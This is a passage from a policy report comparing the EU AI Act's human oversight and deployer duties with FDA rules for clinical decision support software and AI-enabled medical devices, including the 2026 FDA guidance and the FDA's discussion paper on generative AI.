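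Under this exemption, if the provider had sold its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027 and left the design alone, the retailer could buy the tool in 2029 and neither company would owe the high-risk duties. For private buyers, the exemption has no end date. It spares companies from rebuilding products designed before the rules applied, which is fair, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. Providers that update their software every few weeks will probably argue with authorities over which changes are significant.

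Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the design is. A city council using an old CV tool would therefore have to provide for proper oversight by then, while a shop using the same tool might never have to.

The amended literacy duty in Article 4 already applies. Legislators weakened it because they thought a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. For an employer that already uses AI to rank applicants, this softer duty is the Act's main requirement for staff competence until December 2027.

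### Whether medical devices stay under the Act

Annex I has two sections, and the oversight articles apply to a product's AI only if the product is in Section A. AI in Section A products must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and they don't include Articles 14 and 26. The legislators expect the separate laws on those products to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course".

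The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The Commission's pending proposal to reform EU device law, COM(2025) 1023 of 16 December 2025, would move devices to Section B too. The package would also relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

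The argument for moving devices is that manufacturers face duplicate requirements. Device law already requires them to manage risks, run a quality system and, for most AI devices, undergo an outside assessment. The AI Act also requires risk management, a quality system and technical documentation, so a manufacturer may have to show much the same thing under both laws. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs, reported in *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* that speakers at a November conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. The legislators accepted a similar argument for machinery, where they thought the AI Act and machinery law might overlap.

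According to the recitals, the AI Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement product laws without duplicating them. Manufacturers can also include the Act's risk assessment in their existing procedures.

The amendment provides a more limited remedy for any remaining duplication. The new Article 2(13) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be limited because a Section A product law protects people at least as well. These include Article 14, so the Commission could limit the oversight requirement for some devices even if they stay in Section A, but it would first have to identify equivalent protection in device law.

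TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, objects to moving medical devices out of the AI Act. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published in September, it warned against a "sector exit" from the Act under cover of the device reform. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed progress on the reform but saw safety gaps in the member states' position, partly because there would be fewer independent checks. The association has an interest in keeping these checks because testing organisations earn money from them. Patients also have an interest in them, since an outside assessor may find a fault before a device reaches them.

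Overlap with device law is a much weaker reason to drop the hospital's duties than the manufacturer's. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers and has no obvious equivalent to the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Commission's power to limit requirements under Article 2(13) also doesn't extend to Article 26.

Devices could end up being treated like machinery. The Commission must write the substance of Article 14 into machinery law, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. If device law followed the same pattern, the maker of a sepsis alarm would still have to make it possible to override the alarm, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to train its nurses to do so or give them the authority. Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who felt unable to depart from an alert, needed that authority more than another way to override the alert.

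The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely retain it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states have their own position. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, manufacturers and hospitals have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the duties will still apply to them.

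### Who checks oversight before a system goes on sale

For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for every area except biometrics. The provider examines its quality system, design process and technical documentation, then declares that the system meets the requirements. The company that built the CV tool would therefore judge whether a recruiter can oversee it effectively, and no outside body would review that judgement before the first sale.

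Biometric systems face a stricter check. A provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must have the system assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by national authorities.

Device law already requires a notified body to assess most AI medical devices. While devices remain in Section A, that body must also check the AI Act's requirements, so someone other than the manufacturer will look at the oversight design. Bodies that already assess devices can do this for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin.

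Even a notified body can assess only part of human oversight. It can examine whether an alarm has a working override and whether the instructions explain the alarm's weaknesses, but not how a particular hospital will staff a night shift, because the hospital may not have bought the alarm yet. The Act has no procedure for approving a deployer's staffing in advance.

A harmonised standard on human oversight would make both kinds of check easier. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

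The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was among the unfinished ones. Article 14 applies even without it, so providers of hiring tools will have to comply from December 2027 even if the standard is late again. In that case, they would have to decide for themselves what makes oversight effective and assess their own products against their own criteria.

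## When the FDA leaves software unregulated because a clinician can check it

An American company that makes software to advise doctors also judges its own product before the first sale, but it must decide whether device law applies at all. Clinical decision support software falls outside device law if it meets all four criteria that the 21st Century Cures Act added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 520(o)(1)(E). The FDA calls such software "non-device CDS".

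### The case for relying on the clinician

Doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator has approved. A textbook can be wrong, but a doctor can read its recommendations and the evidence for them, and decide whether they apply to the patient. If software gives the same advice and shows its source, it would be odd to require approval for the software but not for the book.

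Supporters made this argument while the bill was before Congress. One of them, Thompson, told Health Data Management that the section rested on a "common-sense notion" (*21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*). Thompson argued that if a physician has all the underlying information and can double-check a recommendation, the software is only supporting the physician and the FDA should not regulate it.

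The argument for relying on a clinician's check is strongest for simple tools. The FDA cites software that warns a doctor not to prescribe a certain type of beta blocker to a patient with asthma. A doctor can confirm the warning in a reference book within minutes, and a formal review of the software would add little. At a webinar in October 2022, an FDA official said that many of the products Congress excluded were low-risk, and that the agency had already chosen not to enforce device rules for them.

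Thompson's argument depends on the physician having *all* of the underlying information, which is easier to provide for a drug warning than for a model trained on thousands of patient records.

### The four criteria

The statute, published by the US government's GovInfo service, puts the criteria in one long sentence. The FDA numbers them:

1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
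2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

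Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it uses. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA has not said how many readings make a pattern. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, suggested in 2022 that developers imagine two clinicians talking in a hallway. One might well mention that a patient's blood pressure was rising, but would be unlikely to go through hundreds of measurements.

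Under Criterion 3, software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. The FDA regards a specific instruction as directing the clinician's judgement, although it now makes a large exception.

One product can contain both software that the FDA regulates as a device and software that it doesn't. If a program lists treatments from a guideline and also reads scans, the statute bars the FDA from regulating the list as a device. The agency may still consider how the list affects the scan-reading software when it assesses that software.

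### What the clinician must be able to see

Criterion 4 makes human oversight part of the definition of a device. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends four steps for meeting the criterion and illustrates them with software for choosing chemotherapy drugs. The software compares a patient's diagnosis and demographic details with outcomes in a database of clinical studies, then gives the doctor a ranked list of drugs approved for that cancer.

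The developer begins by stating what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. In the example, the decision isn't urgent, and the developer expects users to have the time and training to assess clinical studies.

The developer then identifies what information the software needs, how users should obtain it and how good it has to be. Here, the doctor can see that the ranking uses the diagnosis and demographics. A doctor who knows that the patient also has a weak heart can therefore tell that the ranking doesn't reflect this.

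Third, the developer should describe in plain language the algorithm's general approach, the data used to build and test it, and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the people in the data resemble the patient. The chemotherapy software explains how the developer selected the studies, provides the full reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random.

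Finally, the output should give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and disclose what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result. The chemotherapy software explains its ranking, points to the studies that best match the patient, and shows each drug's warnings.

The FDA contrasts this with software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way. That product also identifies its users and inputs, and its users also have enough time to check its recommendations. But it doesn't supply the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient, so it fails Criterion 4 and is a device.

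These two products differ in what they disclose, and the FDA's explanation doesn't mention whether either ranking is good. The maker of the depression software could apparently avoid device law by adding the reports, the matching studies and the drug warnings, without improving a single recommendation. The criteria set no minimum accuracy. That follows from the textbook argument, which relies on the doctor to reject bad advice, but it leaves a doctor who doesn't read the reports with little protection.

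### When the basis is a trained model

The FDA doesn't exclude complex AI from this route. O'Leary said in 2022 that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria. At an online FDA town hall for industry on 11 March, an official said that software built on a large language model may meet Criterion 4 if it lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations well enough (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

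A doctor can follow each step of a guideline from the patient's test result to the recommended drug. With a neural network, it is harder to say what the doctor would be reviewing. The doctor may get a description of the training data and the results of validation studies. Those could show that the software is right nine times out of ten, but not whether it is right about this patient.

The FDA's example of software for mammogram follow-up partly addresses this problem. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reported its overall performance, but the FDA still counts it as a device. The clinician can't tell which information the software takes from the medical record or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The developer also doesn't say how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or whether it tested the algorithm on separate data.

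A developer could answer all of those objections and still leave the doctor unable to trace how the model combined the variables. The comparison with a textbook is weak for such models, because the doctor has to judge whether the software deserves trust in general. That is closer to a regulator's job, and the doctor has only the time between appointments to do it.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

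The FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also expects urgency to worsen automation bias, so it doesn't accept that a full on-screen explanation lets the clinician review the advice independently. The sepsis alarm in Nevada would still have been a device even if it had displayed every variable behind its alert.

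The FDA sensibly leaves software unregulated when the clinician has time to check it, and otherwise has to check the product itself under the rules for medical devices.

However, the FDA has never said how much time is enough. In 2022, Mark Sendak of Duke University asked whether a developer could simply make an algorithm predict further ahead, so that the doctor would have time to read the relevant literature, and whether the agency had a number of hours or days in mind. O'Leary replied that there was no single cut-off because it depended on the condition and on where in the health system the patient was. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the new guidance leaves the question open.

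The FDA's answers at the town hall narrowed the time-critical category a little. Use in an intensive care unit doesn't by itself make software a device, and an alert can be non-device clinical decision support (CDS) if the clinician has time to consider the reasons for it. A warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily disqualify the software either. But the guidance treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without saying how far ahead the software predicts. A developer would struggle to work out a general rule from these examples.

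Having time to review the software's output is also an imperfect sign that a doctor will do so. The guidance cites only one paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias, a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that doctors with plenty of time will check. Criterion 4 also does little about errors of omission. A doctor can examine the reasons for each drug on a list, but may have no reason to think about a drug the software left out.

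### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was much stricter about software that gives a single answer. It significantly narrowed the exemption that the agency had proposed in a 2019 draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that it departed unacceptably from the Cures Act.

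The FDA's 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, cited automation bias as a reason not to exempt software that gave a single answer or supported urgent decisions. The FDA thought clinicians were more likely to accept a recommendation when they saw only one than when they had to choose from a list. Software that gave a specific output, including a risk score for a particular disease, therefore failed Criterion 3. Software for urgent decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4.

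Critics had a reasonable point about the wording. Criterion 3 covers software that provides "recommendations", which includes software that provides only one, and the statutory criteria don't mention urgency.

In January 2026 the FDA moved the test for urgency entirely to Criterion 4. The version issued on 6 January still mentioned urgency under Criterion 3, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight, and the FDA removed the mention when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. But the move gives the test a firmer legal basis, because nobody can "independently review" advice without time to do so.

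The FDA's treatment of software that gives a single answer changed more. Such software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now applies enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the legal requirements, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that gives a single risk score can also qualify.

The best reason for the change is that listing several options can be pointless. If a patient's symptoms and test results leave only one likely diagnosis, adding two improbable ones would satisfy the old rule without helping anyone. But when the software gives only one answer, the doctor relies on it to judge that no other answer was reasonable. The FDA sets no procedure for establishing this, and some of its examples are debatable, such as software that recommends a specific antibiotic when several might suit the same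 patient.

The 2026 guidance also omits the earlier warning that people are more likely to accept a single output, and it cites no new evidence that the warning was wrong. The FDA still lists "level of software automation" as a consideration under Criterion 4 but doesn't explain how much is too much.

Two smaller changes also favour developers. In 2022, the FDA's examples of devices included software that identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The new guidance's non-device examples include a very similar program, which tells the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved the drug, provided that the program meets Criterion 4. The FDA also used to advise developers to summarise the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation. They can now summarise the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user, which may not include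 the logic. The FDA wants to spare clinicians from information overload, which is a real problem, but a shorter explanation also gives a careful doctor less to check.

### Two pairs from the guidance

The FDA illustrates its new policy with pairs of similar products. In one example, software predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test that helps detect heart strain. It gives one score, so it fails Criterion 3, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against it. A doctor can consider whether the score makes sense given the same few facts before discussing treatment with the patient.

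The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, even if the inputs were identical and the explanation just as clear. At the town hall, the FDA said this version fails Criterion 4 because the clinician wouldn't have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction.

The other pair concerns radiology reports. A radiologist examines an image and records the findings, and software turns them into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the report. The FDA would exercise enforcement discretion here too. If the software instead analyses the image and generates the findings itself, the agency intends to regulate it as a device.

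The second product fails Criterion 1 because Congress kept software that analyses medical images under device law, however easily a clinician can check the result. Time doesn't explain the difference, since a radiologist could have plenty of time to compare the draft with the image in both cases. The distinction makes practical sense because in the first case a person has already looked at the image without the software's suggestion. In the second, the radiologist may see the software's findings first and could miss a tumour that the draft doesn't mention.

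Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the reason for each result in their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Four more of their pairs follow the same pattern.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA intends to regulate | Criterion that the regulated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1: it analyses a signal |
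| Drafts a treatment plan for a patient with diagnosed cognitive impairment | Also analyses brain scans | 1: it analyses an image |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | 4: the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4: the clinician has too little time |

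All the products in the left-hand column are still legally devices. The statute excludes non-device CDS from the definition, but enforcement discretion rests on the FDA's stated intentions, and the agency has already changed its policy on single answers once. According to Medmarc, the FDA published the 2026 version without first releasing a draft for comment, so companies might get little warning if it changed the policy again.

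### Intended review and actual review

Suppose a hospital buys the chemotherapy software, and for a year its oncologists prescribe the first drug on every list without opening a study report. The software could still be non-device CDS if the maker designed and labelled it for independent review, because Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends the software to enable. Under the statute, it must not be "the intent" that clinicians rely primarily on the software's recommendations.

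This is a defensible rule for manufacturers, since a company can't control what doctors read. But a company could find out before launch whether doctors can use the explanations. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". When asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, the FDA had no specific recommendations, but said it might request information on testing if it doubted that a product met Criterion 4.

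The developer could easily design a more demanding test by giving oncologists cases in which some rankings contradict the underlying studies, then counting how many they correct. The guidance doesn't require such a test, and it doesn't require developers to record how often customers open the reports after the sale. A developer unsure of its product's status can ask the FDA for a determination, but the agency describes this as optional.

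The guidance isn't binding, so a company could also argue that its software for urgent decisions satisfies the statute because a trained clinician can understand a short explanation within seconds. The FDA would then have to justify its reading of "independently review" using the statute itself.

Under the statute, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded software back under device law after finding that its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must weigh, among other things, the likely severity of harm and whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. The Secretary must also publish a proposal with the supporting evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments and issue a final order. But hospitals may attribute a bad prescription to the doctor who signed it, so evidence against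 the software could accumulate slowly.

### The opposite rule in the EU

The possibility of human review can take software out of device regulation in the US, but in the European Commission's view it does not lower a system's classification under the AI Act. If the Act had a version of Criterion 4, the maker of the retailer's CV tool might avoid the high-risk duties by showing the recruiter how the tool scored each applicant. Instead, because the tool is high-risk, the maker has to provide for effective oversight.

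If the chemotherapy software were a medical device that needed an outside assessment in the EU, it too would be high-risk, even though an oncologist can read the underlying studies.

The Act's nearest equivalent to Criterion 4 is the exception for software that detects patterns in past decisions. That exception is much narrower, because a person must already have completed the assessment that the software examines. Both have the weakness of removing duties that might have helped the reviewers they rely on. Unlike the Act, the FDA's guidance does not require the provider to document its reasoning and register the system, so the agency may not know that a non-device product exists until someone complains about it.

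One advantage of the American rule is that it gives companies a reason to explain their software, since a product that discloses its sources and weaknesses can reach hospitals without being regulated as a device. An EU provider has to explain its high-risk system but gets no exemption for doing so. The American rule seems to suit a drug-interaction checker, because the explanation is short and a doctor can verify it. But a company can get the same exemption for explaining a model whose workings a doctor can't follow, and that explanation is much less useful for catching a mistake.

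## What the FDA asks of AI products that are medical devices

Software that fails any of the four criteria usually stays under device law, as the Nevada sepsis alarm would. Its maker then has duties to the FDA, but no FDA rule imposes a general duty of human oversight like Article 14 of the AI Act. In a letter clearing an insulin-dosing app for sale, the FDA (2025) reminds the maker of its general duties, which are to register and list the product, label it truthfully, follow quality rules for design and manufacturing, and report harm to patients. None of these duties concerns a person's power to question, override or stop the software.

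The FDA addresses human oversight product by product, mainly through each product's intended use. The maker has to state what the software is for and who will use it, and that statement largely determines the evidence the FDA expects. If the software is presented as an aid to radiologists, the maker normally has to show how well radiologists read images with it. Software presented as working alone has to be accurate enough without a radiologist.

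### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, and most need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, which usually need 510(k) clearance. To get it, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, which generally need premarket approval. This requires the maker to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

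A new kind of product has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification. When the FDA grants the request, it creates a classification rule for that type of device, and later makers can use the first product as their predicate.

The rule for a class II device may include special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. The FDA can use them to demand a particular study or warning, so they are the nearest equivalent to Article 14 in device law. They vary a great deal, and the rules for AI imaging software list in detail what a maker has to test and disclose. The insulin app comes under a much older kind of rule, for calculators. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), that rule is sparse, with no detailed list of special controls.

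The 510(k) route also tends to carry the clinician's role over from one product to the next. A company can't start selling a cleared detection aid as software that reads scans without a clinician, because a major change of intended use requires a new submission and probably different evidence.

A clinician's check does not exempt imaging software from FDA review. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain detection and diagnosis software from premarket review if the maker already had clearance for a similar device and a robust plan for monitoring the new one after sale. The FDA refused in April, Serebrov (2026) reports in *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*.

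### Three imaging tools

The FDA's classification rules for imaging software give clinicians very different jobs.

| Type of software | What it does | What the clinician does | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Reads the whole image and makes the diagnosis | Clinicians read more accurately with the software |
| Triage tool | Alerts a specialist to a scan that may be urgent | Reads every scan, including those without an alert | Triage is effective, for example because urgent scans get read sooner, and the software performs well by itself |
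| Autonomous retinal screening | Decides from photographs whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Acts on the result without having to interpret the photographs | The software is accurate in the expected conditions of use, and training enables staff to operate it |

All of these are class II devices. A product's class therefore reveals little about how much a person contributes.

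Under the rule for detection aids, the software may not replace a qualified radiologist's review. To show that the software helps, a maker can have the same clinicians read the same cases with and without it. Where suitable, the rule also allows makers to test the software alone or run side-by-side comparisons instead. OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures, comes under a related rule for software that also helps with diagnosis. The FDA authorised it in 2018, relying partly on a study in which 24 clinicians reviewed 200 cases with and without the software and did better with it.

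A reader study is good evidence that the software and the clinician do better together, but it can hide failures of oversight. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers unaided and 88 with the software. They might have found twelve more because the software marked them, but missed four that they would have found if an unmarked scan hadn't reassured them. The software would deserve clearance on those figures, since eight more patients get a diagnosis. The four misses would still be automation bias, and the maker would have to compare the readings case by case to find them.

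The triage rule deals with missed cases more directly. The software may not remove a scan from the queue or point to a location in the image, and the hospital's usual process must continue alongside it. If the software misses a stroke, a radiologist should still read the scan at the normal time. Viz.ai's stroke software, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2018, looks for blocked large vessels in the brain. The evidence for it included a comparison with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans and data showing that specialists heard about suspected blockages sooner. The main weakness is that moving one scan forward makes others wait, so a false alarm can delay a patient whose scan is urgent.

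With retinal screening, nobody has to check the software's interpretation. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in 2018 for use by health workers who may know little about eye disease. They photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral or another screening in 12 months. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. At that rate it would miss about 13 of every 100 patients who needed a referral, and a doctor might not look at their photographs until the next screening, or ever.

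The FDA accepted evidence of accuracy in place of a clinician's second reading. Its rule still requires a training programme, tests of how training affects users' performance, and a warning that the result is only a screening diagnosis. Under the AI Act, a high-risk retinal screener would have to be designed for effective human oversight, however well it performed in trials. The FDA's approach is easier to defend in a clinic without an eye specialist, where a human check would add little because nobody could judge the photograph.

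### Testing the people who use the software

Human-factors testing examines whether people can use a device safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance focuses on "critical tasks", those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. The maker watches representative users do these tasks in realistic conditions and investigates their mistakes. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, or 30 for an app used by both patients and doctors.

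This comes closer to testing human oversight than anything in Article 14, which doesn't prescribe user trials. But the test's value depends on what the maker counts as a critical task. For a sepsis alarm, a maker could ask nurses to find an alert, read the reasons for it and dismiss it. All of them might succeed without having to decide whether any alert was wrong. A better test would include a patient like the woman with the dialysis catheter and count how many nurses questioned the usual treatment. Even then, 15 nurses would be too few to measure precisely how often nurses follow bad alerts, though enough to reveal a confusing screen.

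In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British device regulators jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under one of them, when a person is in the loop, developers should focus on the performance of the "human-AI team", not just the model, and consider whether people can interpret the model's output. This is sensible because an accurate model can make a team worse if users follow its errors and ignore its correct warnings. However, the principles are not binding and set no required level of performance for the team.

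The FDA gave more detailed advice in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that makers describe how far the device automates the clinical workflow compared with current practice, how users will interact with it, and how its performance was tested. The draft also covers labels and monitoring after sale. A guide from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, covers devices cleared in 2026 and still describes the guidance as a draft.

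### What the FDA leaves to clinicians and hospitals

A clinician can lawfully ignore much of the role the FDA reviewed. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition, within a legitimate professional relationship. Congress left the practice of medicine mainly to the states. This authority lets a doctor use a device in a way its maker never studied when a patient has no better option.

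The same freedom weakens the evidence behind a cleared product. The maker's study may require radiologists to read the whole image, but on a busy evening at work a radiologist might look only at the marked areas. The maker couldn't promote the product for that use, but the FDA generally wouldn't act against the radiologist. The FDA also doesn't decide how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist per hour.

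The FDA has some power over users. It can restrict a device to people with particular training or experience if safe and effective use requires it. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, including through user error. But these rules fall short of the duties that Article 26 of the AI Act places on deployers.

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, members disagreed about whether accountability for such devices was a matter for the FDA, the manufacturer or the health system. According to RAPS, some asked whether the agency should be involved at all, since it does not regulate medical practice. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance because values often differ from place to place. His argument suits staffing decisions, but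 a small hospital would struggle to test a complex model itself.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request also covered how to integrate human oversight when hospitals deploy the devices, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). MedTech Dive reported that in the replies, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

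### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes it harder to define the clinician's role in advance, because software that writes text or holds a conversation can produce far more kinds of output than software that marks a scan. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA left open whether it already has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

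The paper's possible framework rates the risk of each software function on two axes. One is the activity axis, which has four positions, listed in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It gives information that directs someone towards an action.
3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision.
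4. It takes action autonomously.

One axis is how directive the output is. A score for a patient's future risk of heart disease would be non-directive, while telling a patient to seek emergency care would direct an action, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

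The software's autonomy and the harm an error could cause have to be considered together. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's example of software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, which would rank below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin ranks high even though it is only information, because a wrong dose can do serious harm.

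The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency also suggests that software for patients may belong higher on the consequence axis, because patients can't check the output the way a clinician could. Long conversations need realistic testing because a chat that begins with general information may drift into telling the patient what to do.

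*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the framework with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more autonomy means less oversight, which makes harm from a wrong output more likely. That is reasonable if the supervisor catches errors, but "supervision" could describe both a doctor who approves every order and one who has only a minute to cancel an order.

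The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to reviewing products before sale, which borrows from how physicians train and qualify. Makers would first run the finished product through a large set of tests. Several of the ten proposed testing areas concern how the software interacts with people. The tests could examine whether the way it communicates encourages automation bias, whether it expresses false confidence, and whether an AI agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

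Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. The options, in increasing order of rigour, are:

- running the software on past patients' data;
- running it during live care with its output hidden from staff, known as shadow deployment;
- having it deal with actors who play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start.

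The first two options can measure the software's errors, but because no clinician acts on its output, they can't show whether a supervisor would catch those errors. If the FDA gave a product credit for supervision and accepted shadow deployment as the main evidence, it would be assuming that the supervision worked. A study of clinicians using the product would be slower and more expensive, but it could test that assumption. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I to III.

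### Checking a sample after the sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. The clinicians' review would take place after the device has been used on a patient, so it can help only later patients.

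Sampling finds common errors far more easily than rare ones. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 outputs. Clinicians who review 200 random outputs have about an 18% chance of finding one, even if they recognise every mistake they see. They would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Makers could do better by sampling risky cases, such as conversations that mention chest pain, but they would have to know which cases were risky.

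Innolitics, which advises companies seeking FDA clearance, strongly favours less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a model in one population, that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. These are good arguments for monitoring but weaker ones for less testing beforehand, because the company saves money while patients can be harmed before a fault is found. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers and notes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this exchange for other devices, although earlier guidance allowed it.

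### How much should a supervising clinician count?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One disagreement is over whether having a human reviewer should lower a product's position on the risk grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that it should. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI model developers, wants the consequence axis to reflect the urgency of the case and "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the clinical action.

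On that basis, the Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. An app that gathers information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair because a clinician has a real opportunity to correct the first app's output. However, a reviewer's presence and qualifications don't show how often that person catches errors. If having a qualified reviewer were enough to lower a product's risk rating, a company could reduce the evidence it must provide by adding a doctor who approves everything.

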